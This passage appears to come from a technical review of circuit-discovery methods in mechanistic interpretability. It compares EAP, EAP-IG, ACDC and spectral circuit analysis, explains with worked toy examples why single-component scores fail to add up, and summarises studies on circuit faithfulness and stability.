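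| Many small components, of which only the most important matter | Estimate all, then verify the top of the list | Removes false positives at one pass each |
| Missing an important component would be costly | Estimate and verify, then patch random subsets of the rest | Puts an upper limit on the missed effects |
| Whole layers at many positions, too numerous to patch one by one | Search by blocks on one pair, or by random subsets over many | The gradient is unreliable for large patches |
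| A reward with no usable derivative | Measure exactly, or patch groups if there are too many components | These methods need only the reward itself |
| Accurate values for thousands of neurons on one prompt | Measure a random sample and the largest estimates, then shift the rest by the median error | Improves estimates that nobody checks |
| Average effects over thousands of similar prompts | Correct with mean errors from randomly chosen calibration prompts | Spreads the cost of calibration over the whole analysis |

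## What single scores say about connections and circuits

Each score so far estimates the effect of replacing one component on its own. Researchers often keep the highest-ranked components or connections as a circuit and claim that this small part of the network carries out the behaviour. To test the claim, they replace everything outside the circuit at once and check whether M keeps its value. Even exact single effects can predict the result poorly, because the replaced components may affect one another.

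### Why effects do not simply add up

Within one layer, gradient scores add up to the layer's score. Across layers, the sum counts some effects twice. In the small network from the section on computing the estimate, b = 3a and M = a + 2b. Suppose a falls from 1 to 0, so that b falls from 3 to 0 and M from 7 to 0. The score for a is 7 × (−1) = −7, and the score for b is 2 × (−3) = −6. Both scores are exact and they sum to −13, but replacing a and b together lowers M by only 7, because the score for a already includes its effect through b.

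Exact effects can fail to add up even within a layer. If an experimenter replaces two components together, the joint effect is

Δ₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂ + higher-order terms.

H₁₂ holds the mixed second derivatives, which show how the slope for one component changes as the other component changes. No single score contains this interaction term, and a hundred components form 4,950 pairs. For a layer of n components, n second-derivative calculations are enough to measure all the pairs, rather than the order of n² that Zhang and Wang give, because the calculation for component i can return Hⱼᵢδᵢ for every other component j at once. These calculations would still miss interactions among three or more components.

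Redundant components show how much an interaction can hide. Let

M = x + y − xy + 0.3z,

where x, y and z are three components of one layer, all equal to 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The terms in x and y are the OR gate from earlier, so these two components back each other up.

| Components replaced | Change in M |
|---|---|
| x | 0 |
| y | 0 |
| z | −0.3 |
| x and y | −1 |
| x, y and z | −1.3 |

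The interaction between x and y is (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which accounts for the whole loss from removing x and y together. Exact patching and the gradient in the clean run both give them scores of zero. Selecting only the components with nonzero scores would keep z, discard x and y, and preserve 0.3 of the 1.3, or 23%.

### Scoring a connection

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a component's input in a transformer as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. An experimenter can therefore corrupt what one component, the sender, contributes to one particular receiver, and leave its contributions to all the others unchanged. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues, estimates the effect as

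score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥM.

The first factor is the change in the output of the sender u. The second is the gradient of M with respect to the input of the receiver v. Both are vectors in the residual stream, so they have the same dimension, and each connection's score is the dot product of two stored vectors. When the components are attention heads and MLP blocks, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. EAP scores them all with no more passes than ordinary attribution patching.

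The scores of all connections leaving a component add up to that component's own score. In the network with b = 3a, the connection from a directly to the output scores −1 and the one from a to b scores −6, so a scores −7. The connection from b to the output also scores −6, but it carries the same effect as the connection from a to b, one step later. Adding it to the other two would count that effect twice.

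Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for circuits by exact patching. It starts from the complete graph and replaces one connection at a time with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than a threshold, the connection stays corrupted for all later tests. Testing connections in sequence lets ACDC account for redundancy. In the example with x, y and z, it can remove x without changing the output, but removing y then lowers the output by 1, so it keeps y. With a threshold below 0.3, it ends with y and z, which preserve the full output of 1.3.

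Measuring the importance of every connection by recomputation takes about one run per connection. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, although Syed and colleagues call the growth exponential.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand: the John and Mary sentences, the Greater-Than task, and one in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. They varied the size of the circuit and measured how well each method separated the connections in the known circuit from the rest. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it measured the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

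EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded from the line of best fit that EAP overstated the effects about twofold. The result improved further when they ran ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept. They also warned that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy measure of success.

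### Averaging over a path of inputs

EAP gives scores near zero when M is flat at the clean input, so Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two inputs, runs the network on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), with k = 1, …, m.

Here e and e′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted input. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean input. This takes as much computation as 16 forward passes, compared with 4 for EAP. Zhang and Wang timed both methods on GPT-2 small with 100 examples and measured 4.9 seconds for this one and 1.6 seconds for EAP.

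The blends also make the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as a metric, because four of the five points lie away from the clean input.

Suppose x, y and z in the example move in proportion to the blend. The slope of M with respect to x is 1 − y, which is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 at the five points. The average is 0.4, so x and y each score −0.4, while z scores −0.3. EAP uses only the last of the five points and gives x and y scores of zero.

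To find out which scores select better circuits, Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness. They ran GPT-2 small on clean inputs, gave every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value, and calculated

(M of the circuit − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted).

A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's full performance, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted inputs. The selected circuits had 30 to 1,000 connections, and up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful. For comparison, other circuits were selected using the exact effect of each connection.

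| Task | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| John and Mary | Exact scores soon exceed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that") | Exact scores do better up to 500 connections, but EAP and EAP-IG also exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG is about 0.1 above EAP for small circuits |
| Country of a given capital | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 above EAP at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails completely until the circuit has 1,000 connections |
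| Category of a given word | At 2,000 connections, EAP-IG with the divergence reaches about 1 and EAP about half |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which the other methods all ranked high. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming connection within the circuit, so they received only corrupted input. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections. Nanda had earlier found that gradient estimates were poor for the same MLP block.

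The method for turning scores into a circuit also matters. Hanna and colleagues built their circuits with a greedy search because taking the connections with the largest scores gave less faithful results.

### Accuracy for one component, faithfulness for a set

Hanna and colleagues found mixed evidence that EAP-IG estimates the exact effects better than EAP, which is the reason one would expect it to select better circuits. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all connections agreed better with the exact one. In the rankings, EAP-IG was ahead only at the top, where it generally found more of the 50 most important connections, a few of which can decide whether a circuit works.

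Exact scores don't guarantee the best circuit either. On the word-category task, the circuits chosen with exact scores never reached the faithfulness of the best EAP-IG circuit. The example with x, y and z shows how this can happen. Suppose the circuit may contain only one component:

| Scores | x | y | z | Component kept | M preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single effects | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | z | 23% |
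| EAP-IG, five points | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | x or y | 77% |

The scores in the second row are wrong by 0.4 for two of the three components but still select the better circuit. They measure how much each component contributes when all of them change together, which is closer to the test that the circuit has to pass. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether redundancy explains their own results. On the word-category task, they suspect a different cause, that the EAP-IG circuit does well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

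The scores can also become more accurate without making the circuit more faithful. If a correction scales every score by the same factor, the errors may shrink, but the ranking and the circuit stay the same.

Zhang and Wang also treat the two aims as separate when they assess GIM, and the same distinction applies to the batched version of their own second-order correction. In the example, the batched version gives x and y scores of −0.5 each, half of their interaction. Both scores are wrong as estimates of single effects, but with z's −0.3 they add up to −1.3, the exact effect of replacing all three. Zhang and Wang report that their correction also improves circuit faithfulness, and the interaction terms may be part of the reason.

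The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for such methods. It measures how faithful a method's circuits are at a series of sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP-IG with blended inputs has the best average result on MIB, and that other gradient-based methods remain competitive. Because MIB tests circuits, this result doesn't show that EAP-IG gives the most accurate score for a single component.

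A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on what the experimenter leaves intact. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component that sends at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Faithfulness figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule for what to keep.

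The overlap between two circuits also cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on the inputs of another. The circuits for word categories and for capitals shared 58% of the components that appeared in either. The word-category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on word categories.

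### Do the same components recur?

A circuit is supposed to describe how the model does a task, so a new set of prompts for that task should not produce a very different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet examined this for EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that gradient-based scores vary strongly between inputs, and Zhang and Wang cite it for instability when the prompts or the method's settings change.

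*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured the variation on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each task. It ranked components by EAP-IG or RelP on each example, then defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
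| The same for single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

Large components recur from example to example, but removing one task's circuit damages other tasks about as much as its own. Few individual neurons recur, yet removing a task's neurons harms that task far more than removing another task's neurons does.

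Part of the high recurrence follows from the size of the circuits. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components that EAP-IG selected in the two Gemma-2 models. Gemma-2-2B has 26 of these blocks among its 234 components, and the top 10% is 23 components. Any two sets of 23 blocks drawn from these 26 share at least 20, regardless of the examples or tasks. Whole MLP blocks are also among the components whose importance a single gradient estimates least accurately, so their high ranks need exact checks.

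Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Comparisons of circuits between tasks or models should therefore use a single scoring method.

Different circuits don't necessarily mean that the model works differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The task stays the same whether the words are rare or common. They ran ACDC on four ranges of word frequency and one mixed condition, with three fresh sets of prompts for each, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

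The 75 circuits were less specialized than they looked. Circuits from different frequency ranges contained different connections, and circuits for rare words were larger, but the connections found in only one range also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance on their own. Repeated runs within one frequency range also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

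To show that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. The tests detected the difference in the six models that used separate components for the two rules. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. The tests did not examine single token positions or features inside a component, so specialization could still exist there.

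The redundant pair x and y helps explain such findings. ACDC keeps y and z if it tests x first, and x and z if it tests y first. Both circuits preserve all of M, although they share only z. Small differences between prompts can change which circuit ACDC finds. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, and testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. In the example, a majority vote could reliably keep z but might drop x or y depending on the runs, so the resulting circuit needs its own test of faithfulness.

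They chose ACDC because EAP-IG had done badly on their task. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. They explain that the highest-scoring connections may not form an unbroken path from input to output. Hanna and colleagues' results may differ for several reasons, since their experiments used a greedy search, a different model and mostly a graded metric instead of accuracy. Extracting the circuits by exact search took about 736 GPU-hours in total.

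### Ranking components without a corrupted input

The choice of corrupted input is another source of variation, and one recent method does without it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations. Their spectral circuit analysis (SCA) has three steps:

1. For each of 100 prompts, average the gradient over five paraphrases, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel.
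2. Within each layer, separately for attention and MLP weights, find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients. The tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a table of numbers.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of these directions per weight, multiplied by a measure of how well the gradients of different prompts agree.

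They tested the rankings on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M by patching the highest-ranked heads together and measuring the change in M. On the six GPT-2 tasks shown in detail, SCA did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG or better, and on four it was ahead of both within the first ten heads. On the John and Mary task, SCA's top ten heads and EAP-IG's top ten all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients alone, or by the agreement in their direction, worked less well on all six tasks, which supports the claim that the second step matters.

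*Beyond Patching* defines its test as denoising, but the caption of its results describes noising. This makes the curves hard to interpret beyond the comparison between methods.

An SCA score also does not estimate Δ. It has no sign, so it cannot show whether a head raises or lowers a reward. Because it involves no patch difference, a head that does the same thing on the clean and corrupted inputs can still rank high. Redundant components are still a problem. In the example, the slope of M with respect to x is zero as long as y is at its clean value, so the weights that produce x also get no gradient. Paraphrases that leave both components working would not change this.
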